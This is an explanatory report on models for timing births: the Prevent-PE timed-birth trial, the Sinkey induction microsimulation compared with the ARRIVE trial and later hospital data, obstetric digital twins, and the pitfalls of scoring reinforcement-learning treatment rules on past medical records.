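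The researchers seem to have expected fewer cases. Their protocol, *Prevent-PE (Pre-Eclampsia Prevention by Timed Birth at Term)*, assumed a rate of 2.0% under usual care and that the strategy would halve it. Aspirin may have contributed to the higher rate. About 17% of the women were taking it, and Magee and colleagues note that when aspirin prevents preeclampsia before 37 weeks, the disease is likely to appear at term instead.

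Some women also declined or missed their planned date. Leung and colleagues report 83% adherence to the intervention, but they do not say whether this is the share of women who accepted an offer. If it is, and if the women who declined had the same risks as those who accepted, the predicted reduction would fall from 57% to about 47%, so refusals alone would not explain the gap.

The calculation had already allowed for 13% of cases occurring in women with a risk below 1 in 50, whom the offer could not help. In the trial, that share may have been higher under the broader definition, because the model's developers built it to predict preeclampsia and it may be less good at finding women whose only additional sign is, say, a slightly low platelet count.

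Usual care had changed as well. In the records behind the calculation, clinicians started 35% of births. Among the 485 women who answered Goadsby and colleagues' survey after giving birth, clinicians started 45% of births in the usual-care group and 48% in the screening group. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that many women in usual care also had planned births, some early enough to prevent preeclampsia. The strategy may have changed who had a planned birth, and when, more than it changed the number of planned births.

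### What a prevented case is worth

A woman who gives birth at 38 weeks cannot be pregnant with preeclampsia at 39. Earlier birth therefore reduces the number of births with preeclampsia almost by definition, even if it improves no one's health. In the invented example, moving the birth from 41 weeks to 39 lowered the woman's risk from 17% to 9% without changing her risk curve.

The benefit is still real. Preeclampsia can become dangerous within hours, and 45% of the term cases in the 2016 to 2018 records had at least one severe feature. A woman who avoids it is spared urgent treatment and some risk of a seizure or stroke. But if a woman waits and develops preeclampsia at term, her doctors will deliver the baby promptly, and most women treated this way recover well. The health benefit of preventing a case is therefore avoiding the harm that would have happened despite that treatment.

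The trial was too small to measure this harm. Contemporary OB/GYN reports no significant difference in severe adverse events, and King's College London reports no evidence of other harms to mother or baby. The strategy prevented about 67 cases of preeclampsia in the screening group. In the international data behind PIERS-ML, 6.7% of women with preeclampsia had a serious complication within two days. Even at that rate, which is probably too high for English women at term, preventing 67 cases would spare only four or five women a serious complication. A trial of 8,000 could not reliably detect so small a difference.

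Contemporary OB/GYN also reports that more women in the screening group had gestational hypertension. Some of them may have given birth before it could turn into preeclampsia. Clinicians may also have checked women more closely after telling them they were at high risk. In either case, some of the women who avoided preeclampsia probably still had gestational hypertension, a milder diagnosis.

Preventing preeclampsia through earlier birth may also remove a warning of later heart disease. Women who have had preeclampsia are more likely to develop heart disease, partly because the two conditions share risk factors, which an earlier birth does not change. Magee and colleagues point out that doctors would need another way to deal with this risk in women whose preeclampsia they had prevented.

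The results for babies are reassuring about the strategy as a whole. The interval for long neonatal stays runs from about 13 fewer per 1,000 births to 9 more. The effect on emergency caesareans is less certain. Its interval runs from about 7 fewer per 1,000 births to 33 more, so the trial does not rule out an increase larger than the number of preeclampsia cases prevented.

These averages also include the four fifths of screened women who received no offer. An extra 9 long stays per 1,000 women overall would mean about 45 per 1,000 among those who received one. Births at 37 weeks are the main concern. If risks were distributed as in the earlier records, only about 65 women in the trial had a risk high enough for birth at that date. Even if planned birth at 37 weeks had doubled long neonatal stays among their babies, it would have added only four or five to the total of 261. The trial therefore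 cannot show that planned birth at 37 weeks is safe for babies.

### The weighing behind the schedule

The model estimates only the risk of preeclampsia and gives no figure for the baby. The schedule balances the mother's risk against the baby's. It allows birth at 37 weeks only when the mother's risk is at least 1 in 2, because a baby born then is more likely to need care, and this threshold falls as the baby matures. These cut-offs work like an unstated maternal weight α. A clinician who sees "risk 1 in 4, offer birth at 38 weeks" cannot tell how the designers weighed a case of preeclampsia against a stay in a neonatal unit.

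The same team has already changed the schedule for a second trial, which it registered before the first trial's results appeared. ISRCTN's *Pre-eclampsia prevention by timed birth at term 2 (PREVENT-2)* (2025) sets a target of 8,000 women. The threshold is now 1 in 100, and the trial will offer every woman above it birth at 39 weeks. Women with a risk of 1 in 5 or more will also have weekly blood-pressure checks, daily home readings and another scan.

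The new schedule avoids routine births at 37 and 38 weeks, but it prevents fewer cases among the women at highest risk. In the 2023 figures, about 42% of the preeclampsia cases in the highest-risk tenth led to birth before 39 weeks. Under the new plan, planned birth would come too late to prevent these cases, so clinicians would have to catch them early through monitoring. The lower threshold will also include women for whom planned birth prevents fewer cases. For women with a risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, the old schedule needed 29 planned births to prevent one case, although planning birth at 39 weeks instead of 40 should require fewer.

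The researchers are recommending the general approach without waiting for the second trial. In *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, Magee, von Dadelszen and Nicolaides (2026) argue for organising antenatal care around early prediction and monitoring that depends on each woman's risk.

### An offer that women could refuse

Under the trial's rules, the model's result led only to an offer. Staff told each screened woman her risk, what it meant for her care and which week, if any, they proposed for the birth. She could decline, and one staff member told Leung and colleagues that a woman might not want a timed birth, "but that's her choice". A woman who accepted could have an induction or ask for a caesarean.

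Before the birth, 84% of the screened women who answered the survey agreed that staff had respected their preferences. Afterwards, 61% agreed, 8% disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral. Women in usual care answered almost the same way (59% agreed after the birth), although nobody had given them a risk estimate or a date. The answers therefore reflect how women felt about the trial in general and are weak evidence of how freely a high-risk woman could refuse. The response rate was also low, and women with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

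Staff had more doubts. Of the 65 who answered Leung and colleagues' survey, 69% found the trial acceptable, but 43% were uncomfortable being part of it. Some midwives were reluctant to intervene in what they saw as a normal process. One interviewee thought women were overwhelmed at the scan, where they received four information sheets and four consent forms with little time to read them. Another stressed that women needed time to consider their result and that rushing them would damage trust.

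Women also need to see induction compared with waiting. Leung and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most British hospital leaflets instead compare it with labour that starts by itself. But a woman who declines induction can only wait, which may end in spontaneous labour, preeclampsia or an induction a week or two later. Telling the woman in the invented example only that "your risk is 1 in 6" omits how planning an earlier birth would change that risk. Her clinician could tell her that about 17 in 100 women like her would develop preeclampsia by 41 weeks if they stayed pregnant, compared with about 9 in 100 if they planned to give birth at 39 weeks, and could give the baby's risks for the same two dates.

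## Induction at 39 weeks: a microsimulation, a trial and later practice

Most first-time mothers who reach 39 weeks have no medical reason to deliver immediately. Doctors used to discourage elective induction, which is inducing labour without a medical reason, partly because they believed it led to more caesareans. *Elective induction of labor at 39 weeks among nulliparous women* (Sinkey, Lacevic and colleagues, 2018) compared it with waiting, using a microsimulation, which moves invented patients through pregnancy one at a time. A randomised trial comparing the same two options appeared less than four months later, and researchers have since studied elective induction in ordinary hospitals. The simulation can therefore be checked against a trial, as with timed birth for preeclampsia, and the trial can be checked against everyday care.

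### How a simulated woman gives birth

The model covers healthy women expecting a first child, with a single baby lying head down. Under the induction strategy, every woman has an induction at 39 weeks. Under the waiting strategy, a random draw determines whether she goes into labour in week 39, needs an induction for a medical reason, or stays pregnant. If she stays pregnant, the program draws again for week 40. Any woman still pregnant at 41 weeks has an induction.

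Another draw determines whether the birth is vaginal or caesarean. Further draws determine the mother's health, from no complications to intensive care or death, and whether the baby is stillborn, dies after birth, falls ill or is healthy. The researchers simulated at least 100,000 women this way, adding more until the results stopped changing.

For caesareans, all these draws approximate a weighted average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of waiting women give birth in week 39, 35% in week 40 and 25% at 41 weeks, with caesarean rates of 15%, 25% and 40%. The overall rate is:

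0.40 × 15% + 0.35 × 25% + 0.25 × 40% = about 25%

If the rate at 41 weeks were 60% instead, the overall rate would be about 30%. Simulating more women would not reveal which figure was right.

Sinkey and colleagues took most of their caesarean rates from the Consortium on Safe Labor, a set of records from 19 American hospitals between 2002 and 2008. The rates depended on the Bishop score, a rating of how ready the cervix is for labour. The records lacked rates for 41 weeks, so the researchers fitted a curve to the available data and extended it. The model used 101 estimates from published evidence and 14 derived calculations. Where the researchers found no data, they entered their best estimates.

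They acknowledge that most of the evidence was observational and open to bias, but list random sampling of inputs as one way they tried to overcome this. Random sampling can show how much the results vary when an input is uncertain, but it cannot correct an input that is wrong on average. If doctors in the old records mainly induced women who were likely to have an easy birth, every run of the model would make induction look better than it is.

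### Weights that could not change the answer

The model predicted that induction would reduce caesareans from 35.9% to 13.9%, maternal complications from 21.2% to 16.5%, and severe newborn complications from 12.1% to 9.4%. It also predicted fewer stillbirths and newborn deaths. Maternal deaths were too rare to show a clear difference.

To combine harm to the mother and the baby, Sinkey and colleagues gave them these weights:

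- Mother: 1 ÷ (1 + x)
- Baby: x ÷ (1 + x)

The mother's weight is the same kind of number as α in the Arizona model. Setting x = 1 counts both patients equally. According to the article, x = 2 makes the mother's health twice as important, but the formula gives her a weight of one third and the baby two thirds. A second ratio set how much illness counted relative to death.

Induction came out ahead whatever the weights, so the slip did not affect the conclusion. It would matter in a tool whose advice depended on x, because a clinician who tried to favour the mother would favour the baby instead.

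The weights made no difference because waiting had higher predicted risks for both patients, with 4.7 percentage points more complications for the mother and 2.7 for the baby. The result therefore holds for people with very different values, but only if the predicted risks are right.

The weights also covered only health. Many women want labour to start by itself, and no value of x can represent that wish. A display of the strategy that scores best in the model would therefore leave out one of the main reasons for choosing to wait. Sinkey and colleagues say that the patient should make the final decision.

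### What the trial found

*Labor Induction versus Expectant Management in Low-Risk Nulliparous Women* (Grobman, Rice and colleagues, 2018) reports on ARRIVE, a trial at 41 American hospitals that randomly assigned 6,106 women in week 38 to induction or waiting. The 3,062 women in the induction group were to be induced in the first five days of week 39. The 3,044 in the waiting group were to avoid elective delivery until 40 weeks and 5 days, and their doctors were to start delivery by 42 weeks and 2 days. The median birth was at 39.3 weeks in the induction group and 40.0 weeks in the waiting group.

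The main outcome, a composite of death or severe complications in the baby, occurred in 4.3% of the induction group and 5.4% of the waiting group, a relative risk of 0.80 (0.64 to 1.00). The difference narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Most of it came from babies who needed help with breathing (91 with induction and 127 with waiting).

Caesareans were less common with induction (relative risk 0.84, 0.76 to 0.93), with one fewer for every 28 women. High blood pressure disorders were also less common, at 9.1% compared with 14.1%. Women in the induction group spent longer on the labour ward (a median of 20 hours compared with 14) but reported slightly less pain and slightly more control.

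| Outcome | Simulation: induce | Simulation: wait | ARRIVE: induce | ARRIVE: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 13.9% | 35.9% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| Severe newborn complications (ARRIVE includes deaths) | 9.4% | 12.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The simulation correctly predicted which strategy would have fewer caesareans, but it predicted a difference of 22 percentage points, about six times the 3.6 points found in the trial. It predicted the relative reduction in newborn complications more accurately. Induction reduced them by 22% in the model and 20% in the trial, although the two used different lists of complications and the model's rates were more than twice as high as the trial's.

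A hospital that planned its services using the simulation would overestimate the caesareans avoided about sixfold. Sinkey and colleagues calculated that induction would avoid 21,980 caesareans per 100,000 births and suggested a saving of about $3,900 for each, or roughly $86 million. The same calculation with the trial's results gives about 3,600 caesareans avoided and $14 million saved, before subtracting the cost of longer stays on the labour ward.

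National birth records could have revealed the problem without a trial. Wood, Freret and colleagues (2023), in *Rates of Induction of Labor at 39 Weeks and Cesarean Delivery*, studied low-risk first-time mothers who gave birth at 39 weeks or later. Before the trial's publication, 12.6% had an induction at 39 weeks and 25.0% had a caesarean. If the model's two caesarean rates had applied to these women, about 33% would have had a caesarean. The groups do not match exactly, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the model's 35.9% caesarean rate.

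The model's results for women with an unripe cervix are also odd. It predicted caesarean rates of 8.0% with induction and 26.1% with waiting for these women, both lower than its rates for all women. An unripe cervix normally makes a caesarean more likely, as Grobman and colleagues confirmed in the trial. The figures might make sense as shares of all simulated women, but Sinkey and colleagues do not describe them that way.

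### Deaths too rare for the trial

In ARRIVE, two babies died in the induction group and three in the waiting group. The relative risk was 0.66, but the confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 3.33, so induction might prevent most deaths or more than triple them. Grobman and colleagues state that the trial was too small to compare rare outcomes.

A simulation can combine a stillbirth rate from national records with delivery patterns from hospital data to estimate a difference that no trial has measured. However, the estimate depends on how well those data apply to the women in question.

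An Australian study gives some idea of how far off the model was. *Perinatal mortality and other severe adverse outcomes following planned birth* (Crawford, Carlo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 472,520 low-risk pregnancies in Queensland between 2000 and 2021, including those of women who had given birth before. The figures below are per 10,000 pregnancies.

| Deaths per 10,000 | Induce | Wait |
|---|---|---|
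| Simulation: stillbirth | 0 | 13 |
| Queensland: stillbirth | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation: newborn death | 12 | 25 |
| Queensland: newborn death | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| ARRIVE: either | 6.5 (2 deaths) | 9.9 (3 deaths) |

The simulated rate of newborn death with waiting was about nine times the Queensland rate. Part of the gap in stillbirths may exist because the Queensland waiting group included only women still pregnant at 40 weeks, which excluded any stillbirths in week 39.

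ARRIVE was too small to compare deaths between the strategies, but its results cast doubt on the model's death rates. The model predicted a combined 38 stillbirths and newborn deaths per 10,000 with waiting, or 11 to 12 in a group the size of the trial's waiting group. If that rate were right, the chance of three or fewer deaths would be only about 0.3%. The trial counted newborn deaths only until the baby left hospital, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

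Even the Queensland study did not establish whether induction prevents deaths. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.17, which includes 1 (no difference). At the unadjusted Queensland rates, a trial would need about 50,000 women in each group to detect the difference reliably. Clinicians will probably have to rely on records and models for evidence on stillbirth for a long time.

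Simulated women provide no new evidence about stillbirth, because they reproduce the rate that the researchers entered, with some random variation. A large number of them can still make such an estimate look stronger than it is. A commentary in Contemporary OB/GYN presented the model as an answer to the small size of earlier trials, since it simulated more women than any trial could enrol. *Caesarean Section frequency in Nulliparous Women induced at 39 weeks* (2024), a small randomised study, describes the model as a large study of 100,000 and groups it with "these large trials".

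Sinkey and colleagues reported p < 0.0003 for the difference in stillbirths, but anyone could make that p-value smaller by running the simulation for longer. It reflects only the randomness of the simulation's draws, not errors in its inputs.

### Michigan's ordinary hospitals

In response to ARRIVE, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that doctors could reasonably offer induction at 39 weeks to low-risk first-time mothers. *Outcomes of Elective Induction of Labor at 39 Weeks* (2023) uses 2020 records from a statewide group of Michigan maternity hospitals to compare 1,558 women who had an elective induction with 12,577 who waited.

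Caesareans were more common after induction (30.1%) than among women who waited (23.6%). The induced women were also more than twice as likely to be 35 or older, so the researchers used propensity score matching, which pairs patients whose recorded characteristics suggest they were about equally likely to receive a treatment. Among the matched women who waited, 30.7% had a caesarean, almost the same as with induction. The higher rate after induction in the first comparison therefore seems to reflect differences between the women more than any effect of induction.

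The Michigan study's finding of no benefit is imprecise. With about 1,558 women in each matched group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of induction runs from 4 percentage points fewer caesareans to 3 points more, which just includes the trial's reduction of 3.6 points. The two studies conflict more in relative terms, because the trial's estimate of 0.84 falls outside the Michigan interval of about 0.88 to 1.09. The Michigan study is good evidence against a reduction as large as Sinkey and colleagues predicted, but only weak evidence against a small one.

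Some results agreed with the trial. High blood pressure disorders were less common with induction (5.5% versus 9.2%), although this comparison was made before matching and included all the women who waited.

In *Labor induction doesn't always reduce caesarean birth risk*, an article from the University of Michigan's health system, Mostafavi reports the Michigan researchers' explanations. One is that they analysed existing records, while ARRIVE's staff collected data during the trial. Another concerns who agreed to take part in ARRIVE. About 72% of the women approached declined, and those who joined had gone through a careful consent process. Lisa Kane Low, the Michigan study's senior author, suggests that outcomes may have been better because participants fully accepted induction, whereas American women in ordinary care often feel pressured into it.

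Willingness alone cannot explain the difference between ARRIVE's two groups, because the trial assigned willing women to induction at random. But willingness could explain why the benefit was smaller elsewhere. A woman who wants an induction may be happier to continue through a long early labour, and her doctors may wait longer before turning to a caesarean. The Michigan study did not test this.

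The women also differed in age. Only 3.7% of ARRIVE's induction group were 35 or older, compared with 12.1% in Michigan, and the median age in the trial was about 24. The caesarean rate after induction was 18.6% in the trial and 30.1% in Michigan. A Michigan doctor who quoted the trial's figure to her patients would have greatly understated their risk of a caesarean, even if the trial had measured the effect of induction perfectly.

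### Larger studies still disagree

Later research has not resolved the disagreement. *Analysis of Obstetric Outcomes by Hospital Location, Volume, and Teaching Status* (Hersh, Bullard and colleagues, 2023) covered 455,044 births and found lower odds of caesarean with induction in every type of hospital except those with few births, where there was no significant difference. Grobman and Caughey's 2019 meta-analysis of cohort studies, which Crawford and colleagues cite, also found fewer caesareans with induction at 39 weeks (relative risk 0.83, 0.74 to 0.93).

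Unlike ARRIVE, which included only first-time mothers, the Queensland study found that induction was associated with higher odds of caesarean in that group (1.12, 1.08 to 1.17). The study's summary reports much lower odds with induction (0.54), but that figure also includes women who had given birth before. Crawford and colleagues nevertheless describe their caesarean findings as consistent with the trial. Some of the induced women may have had medical problems that the records did not capture, which could explain an increase of this size.

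National trends are not much help either. After the trial's publication, Wood and colleagues found that 15.0% of low-risk first-time mothers had an induction at 39 weeks, compared with the 13.8% expected from earlier trends. The caesarean rate was 24.7%, against an expected 25.1%. If every 28 inductions avoid one caesarean, an extra 1.2 percentage points of inductions should lower the caesarean rate by only about 0.04 points, a tenth of the observed fall, so something else probably contributed. The fall also did not hold up in all of the researchers' checks.

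A French trial may show whether ARRIVE's result applies outside the United States. Veeva's *Labor induction in low risk nulliparous women at 39 weeks of gestation*, a registry entry, criticises American advice for relying mainly on a secondary outcome from a single trial, and notes that French obstetric practice is different. The French trial is due to enrol 4,200 women and finish in June 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *Labor Induction in Low-risk Nulliparous Women at 39 Weeks of Gestation*.

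### The same problem in tools that learn from data

Researchers designed the Sinkey model's branches and entered its probabilities themselves, without machine learning. A machine-learning tool estimates probabilities from patient records, but those records also come from particular women and hospitals. If clinicians use the tool elsewhere, its probabilities have to be accurate there, just as the Consortium's caesarean rates had to be. The probabilities may also be harder to check, because a learned model often has no table of inputs that an obstetrician could read and question.

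Training a model on data from a good trial does not remove the problem. *Customized probability of vaginal delivery with induction of labor* describes two statistical models built from ARRIVE, one for women who had an induction and one for women who waited. Together they could estimate a woman's chance of a vaginal birth under each choice. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly builds a model on some of the patients and tests it on the rest. This shows how well the models predict outcomes for other women in ARRIVE, but not for women like those in Michigan.

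The models also lost some of the benefit of randomisation. They used data from 4,661 of the 6,106 women, and the induction model included only those who had an elective induction within the planned five days. It left out women in the induction group who went into labour before their appointment, although similar women in the waiting group could be included. This could make induction look worse, because women who go into labour early may be more likely to have a vaginal birth.

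Developers sometimes try to adapt a trial's result by multiplying the local caesarean rate by its relative risk. For the matched Michigan women, this would give a rate of about 26% with induction (0.84 × 30.7%), but the observed rate was 30.1%. Adjusting for a hospital's usual caesarean rate therefore may not be enough if induction has a different effect on that rate there.

A display for a first-time mother at 39 weeks could show the hospital's recent caesarean rate after elective induction next to the trial's rates, which were 186 per 1,000 with induction and 222 per 1,000 with waiting. If the hospital's rate were 300 per 1,000, the clinician would know not to promise her the trial's result. Stillbirth should have a separate row, with a note that the figures come from records or a model and that no trial has been large enough to confirm the difference.

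## Simulated pregnancies and learned treatment rules

Sinkey and colleagues chose two strategies in advance and compared them on simulated women. An algorithm could instead learn a strategy from simulated women or real patients' records, finding which combinations of blood pressure, platelet count and gestational age should prompt delivery. Researchers have also proposed simulating an individual patient so that her doctor could compare delivering today with waiting another week. Both approaches need a reliable way to test their advice before patients follow it.

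### A digital copy of one pregnancy

A digital twin is a computer model of one object or person, updated with new measurements as they arrive. Myers (2025), in *How a Virtual Cervix Can Save Lives*, compares it to the virtual aircraft that engineers use to run thousands of what-if scenarios and find design problems.

In *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2026) propose digital twins for high-risk pregnancies. Each digital twin would use the mother's condition, the baby's condition and gestational age to estimate how the disease would probably progress under different management plans, including planned delivery. Clinicians could use these estimates to explain the choice to the patient, and would still make the decision with her.

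According to Xu and colleagues, a model approaches a digital twin only if it represents one patient, takes in her new data repeatedly, combines the kinds of data the question needs, gives results clinicians can interpret, and supports a specific decision or simulates realistic options. Running PIERS-ML every day would not qualify, because it applies the same general formula to each day's results and simulates nothing. Xu and colleagues call a fully working obstetric twin "an aspirational goal", and *Modelling maternal cardiovascular adaptation to pregnancy*, a review of heart and circulation models, says that such twins "may one day" exist.

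*Single-cell–level digital twins for preterm birth prevention strategies* (Einhaus, Neidlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes SIMCO, which simulates how drugs might delay labour. The researchers exposed blood from 11 pregnant and 8 non-pregnant volunteers to nine drug treatments and trained a model on the immune cells' responses. They applied the model to blood samples from a separate group of pregnant women and compared the predicted timing of labour with and without each drug. A form of folate and a combination of aspirin and lansoprazole, a stomach-acid drug, gave the most promising simulated delays. SIMCO could help researchers choose drugs for a trial, but it does not estimate what would happen to a mother or baby if doctors delivered now.

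Another working model, in *Advanced Predictive Analytics for Fetal Heart Rate Variability Using Digital Twin Integration*, uses heart-rate patterns to sort babies into four acid–base states, which indicate whether a baby is short of oxygen. Its output could be one input to a delivery decision. The "nutritional digital twin" in *Artificial intelligence for personalized multiple micronutrient supplementation in maternal health* would compare supplement plans for mother and fetus but is still a proposal.

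More measurements alone will not turn these parts into a tool for delivery timing. A woman cannot deliver the same baby at both 35 and 37 weeks, so a digital twin's estimate for the option she did not choose can never be checked against her own outcome. Xu and colleagues accept that comparing management plans requires causal methods, and that knowing which inputs drove a prediction does not show what would happen if a doctor changed them.

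### No learned rule for delivery timing yet

As of December 2026, no system published in the past two years appears to both learn a delivery-timing rule and report its effects on mother and baby separately, so there is no display, human oversight or results from such a system to judge.

The closest work on this topic is a conference abstract by Gagliuso, Green and colleagues in *Poster Session 1* (2026). The researchers compared planned delivery at 33, 34, 35, 36 and 37 weeks for placenta accreta with placenta previa, in which the placenta grows too deeply into the womb and covers the cervix. They modeled a theoretical group of 2,565 women, about the number affected in the United States, and counted deaths and intensive care among the mothers, deaths and delayed development among the babies, and quality-adjusted life years. The study tests only these five fixed times and does not include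 a learned rule for when to deliver a particular patient.

Other researchers have applied learning algorithms to childbirth without addressing its timing. *Multi-Group Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Health in Childbirth* (2021) looked for treatment rules for women with existing conditions, and *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage* (2025) concerns the dose of oxytocin, which strengthens contractions. The best evidence on how such rules fail comes from studies of diabetes, stroke and intensive care.

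### Learning a rule from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a rule for making successive choices from the rewards that follow them. For delivery timing, the algorithm would take a woman's condition as input each week, choose "wait" or "deliver", and receive a score after the birth. Waiting is difficult to evaluate because it produces no immediate score, and its value depends on what happens later and on how well doctors respond.

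One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the final score for each choice in each situation. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward this week + best estimate for next week − old estimate)

Suppose a perfect outcome scores 0 and harm makes the score negative. For women with mild preeclampsia at 36 weeks, the current estimated scores are −10 for delivering and −12 for waiting. One woman waits and is still well a week later, when her best choice has an estimate of −6. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for waiting rises to −12 + 0.1 × (−6 + 12) = −11.4. If she had instead developed severe disease, with a best estimate of −40, the estimate for waiting would have fallen to −14.8. After many women, the estimates settle, and the rule is to pick the choice with the higher estimate.

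Demirtas solved the same kind of problem by working backwards from 42 weeks, but had to supply the weekly probabilities first. Q-learning needs only examples of what followed each choice.

Someone must still decide how many points to subtract for each harm. A reward that subtracts 10 points for a mother's stroke and 2 for a baby's stay in intensive care sets how much the mother's outcomes count relative to the baby's, and that weight is hard to see or change after training. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) tests a possible remedy on intensive care records. The algorithms keep the objectives separate and learn a range of rules, so users can choose their priorities afterwards without retraining. For delivery timing, a clinician could then see how the advice changed as the mother's outcomes counted for more. However, the researchers evaluated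 these rules only on old records.

### Scoring a rule on old records

An algorithm cannot learn by trying dangerous choices on pregnant women, so most medical researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns a treatment rule from records of past care. They usually test the rule on past records too, although these show only what followed the doctors' own choices.

One solution is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule would have done, then give extra weight to those whose care was unusual. For a rule that always makes a definite choice, a patient's weight is:

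- 0 if her doctors departed from the rule at any point
- 1 ÷ (the chance that doctors would make that whole series of choices for a patient like her) if they followed it throughout

Suppose the rule is to wait at 34 and 35 weeks and deliver at 36. The hospital has records of 1,000 similar women, and each week its doctors' decisions matched the rule 30% of the time. Only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the women, or 27, received care that matched the rule in all three weeks, so each of them represents about 37 women.

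If the rule's true complication rate is 4%, the 27 would have about one complication on average. But there is a 33% chance of seeing none, which would make the rule look safe, and a 29% chance of seeing at least two, which would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is, or worse. If the rule had ten decisions instead of three, almost nobody would be left to count.

Unequal weights make the score even less reliable. Imagine that 26 of the women have a weight of 20, while the last had such unusual care that her weight is 500. If she alone has a complication, the estimated rate is 500 ÷ 1,020, or 49%. If one of the others has the only complication, it is 2%. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

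(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 1,020² ÷ 260,400 = about 4

So the 1,000 records contain about as much information on this rule as four equally weighted patients would.

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that reweighting data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients gave an effective sample size of 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 patients. Rhee had set a minimum of 10% and so rejected reweighting. Reweighting also cannot remove confounding by factors missing from the records.

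The main alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a second model on the records to predict the total reward that would follow if doctors used the rule from then on. It uses data from every patient, but where doctors rarely made the choice the rule recommends, the score depends on predictions based on little data.

### A diabetes simulator exposes false scores

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 medical studies of offline reinforcement learning. Three studies tested their rules prospectively in people, two tested them in a simulator, and the other 45 evaluated them only on old records. Frost and colleagues then used a simulator to check whether scores calculated from old records can be trusted.

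The simulator contains 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, and American regulators accept it in place of animal studies for testing insulin-control software. A trained program, in the clinician's role, adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three algorithms on the resulting records, either with the original timings or after grouping the data into two- or four-hour blocks, as many medical studies do. They then used each learned rule to treat the virtual patients and compared the results with the rule's offline score.

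When the data were grouped into four-hour blocks, every algorithm produced a rule that did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than rules learned from the original timings. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the rules achieved. A team with only the old records would have seen an apparent improvement and might have started a trial in patients.

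This happened partly because grouping the data reversed cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 2:10 and the clinician raises the insulin at 2:20. A common method groups data into blocks of time and pairs each treatment with the readings from the previous block. The insulin increase then appears to respond to the earlier, normal glucose, and the jump appears to follow the increase. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs in real intensive care records.

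Weekly pregnancy data could produce the same error. If a woman's blood pressure rises on Tuesday and her doctors deliver the baby on Wednesday, a weekly record might pair the delivery with the previous week's normal reading. An algorithm could then learn that doctors deliver babies when the mother's blood pressure is normal, and that high blood pressure follows delivery.

Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate with the original timings, so offline scores are not always wrong. But the simulated conditions made evaluation easier. The clinician was a program that probably reacted to little outside the records, whereas a doctor may notice that a woman looks ill. Frost and colleagues also chose the times between decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over fully to more complex care.

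### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Rhee's study shows how a learned rule can appear to beat doctors when its apparent advantage mainly reflects how ill the patients were. The rule chose among six drug strategies for preventing another stroke, and the reward depended mostly on disability three months later. Fitted Q-evaluation first estimated the rule's advantage over doctors at 0.0069 points (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014). After Rhee added a penalty for getting worse in the first three days, the estimate rose to 0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014). This result also passed a standard check on whether an unrecorded cause could explain it.

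Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information that excluded the treatment, and rewarded the rule only for doing better than predicted. This reduced the rule's advantage to 0.0033. Adjusting the penalty for early worsening in the same way reduced the advantage further, to 0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007), which is compatible with no improvement. With disability at one year as the outcome, an apparent gain of 0.0133 disappeared.

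In principle, this adjustment should not have mattered, because subtracting the same number from a patient's score under every treatment cannot change which treatment is best for her. But the advantage shrank, which suggests that the scoring method had been counting differences between patients as benefits of the rule. Rhee estimates that the adjustment might also hide up to 27% of a real benefit, and the final interval does not rule out a small one. But even the gain of 0.0101 was about 6% of the smallest difference that doctors consider worthwhile.

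The same mistake is easy to make with preeclampsia, because a baby's outcome depends heavily on the week of birth and on how ill the mother already was. A researcher who rewards a treatment rule when babies are healthy should check whether the rule still has an advantage after subtracting the outcome expected anyway.

The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, *Position* (2024) found that the performance of learned rules varied greatly with the measure used, and that random choices sometimes beat them. A single favourable offline score is therefore too weak a reason for a hospital to adopt a delivery rule.

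### When the simulator already contains the answer

Simulated patients avoid these problems only if the simulator's assumptions are right. If one assumption is that early delivery prevents harm, a learning algorithm will find a rule that recommends early delivery, and the rule will appear to prevent harm when tested in the same simulator, even if the assumption is wrong.

The error can occur unintentionally. In the earlier example of 100 women with preeclampsia, the recorded complication rates were 2.5% with immediate delivery and 30% with waiting, even though the choice did not affect any woman's risk.

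Suppose a developer builds a simulator from those two rates. An algorithm trained in it will learn to deliver everyone. When tested in the same simulator, this rule will result in 2.5 complications per 100 women instead of the hospital's 8. In real care, the rate would still be 8 per 100, and some babies would be born early without benefit.

The error can also favour waiting. The Arizona model contains no stillbirths, so an algorithm trained in it could never learn to choose delivery to prevent stillbirth. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of simulators learned from patient data, warns that these simulators can amplify bias when they are wrong and argues that any treatment rule learned from one needs prospective validation.

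A partial safeguard is to compare the simulator with outcomes that its builders did not use to set it up. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) does this for a Nigerian WhatsApp service that sends health messages to mothers. Under the service's existing practice, 98.7% of message offers failed in the simulator and 99.4% in reality. The simulator overstated how many mothers would return within 30 days (43.2%, against 37.8% in reality). The researchers point out that this error favours a strategy of waiting for mothers to write first, so the finding that waiting still performed worse is more convincing.

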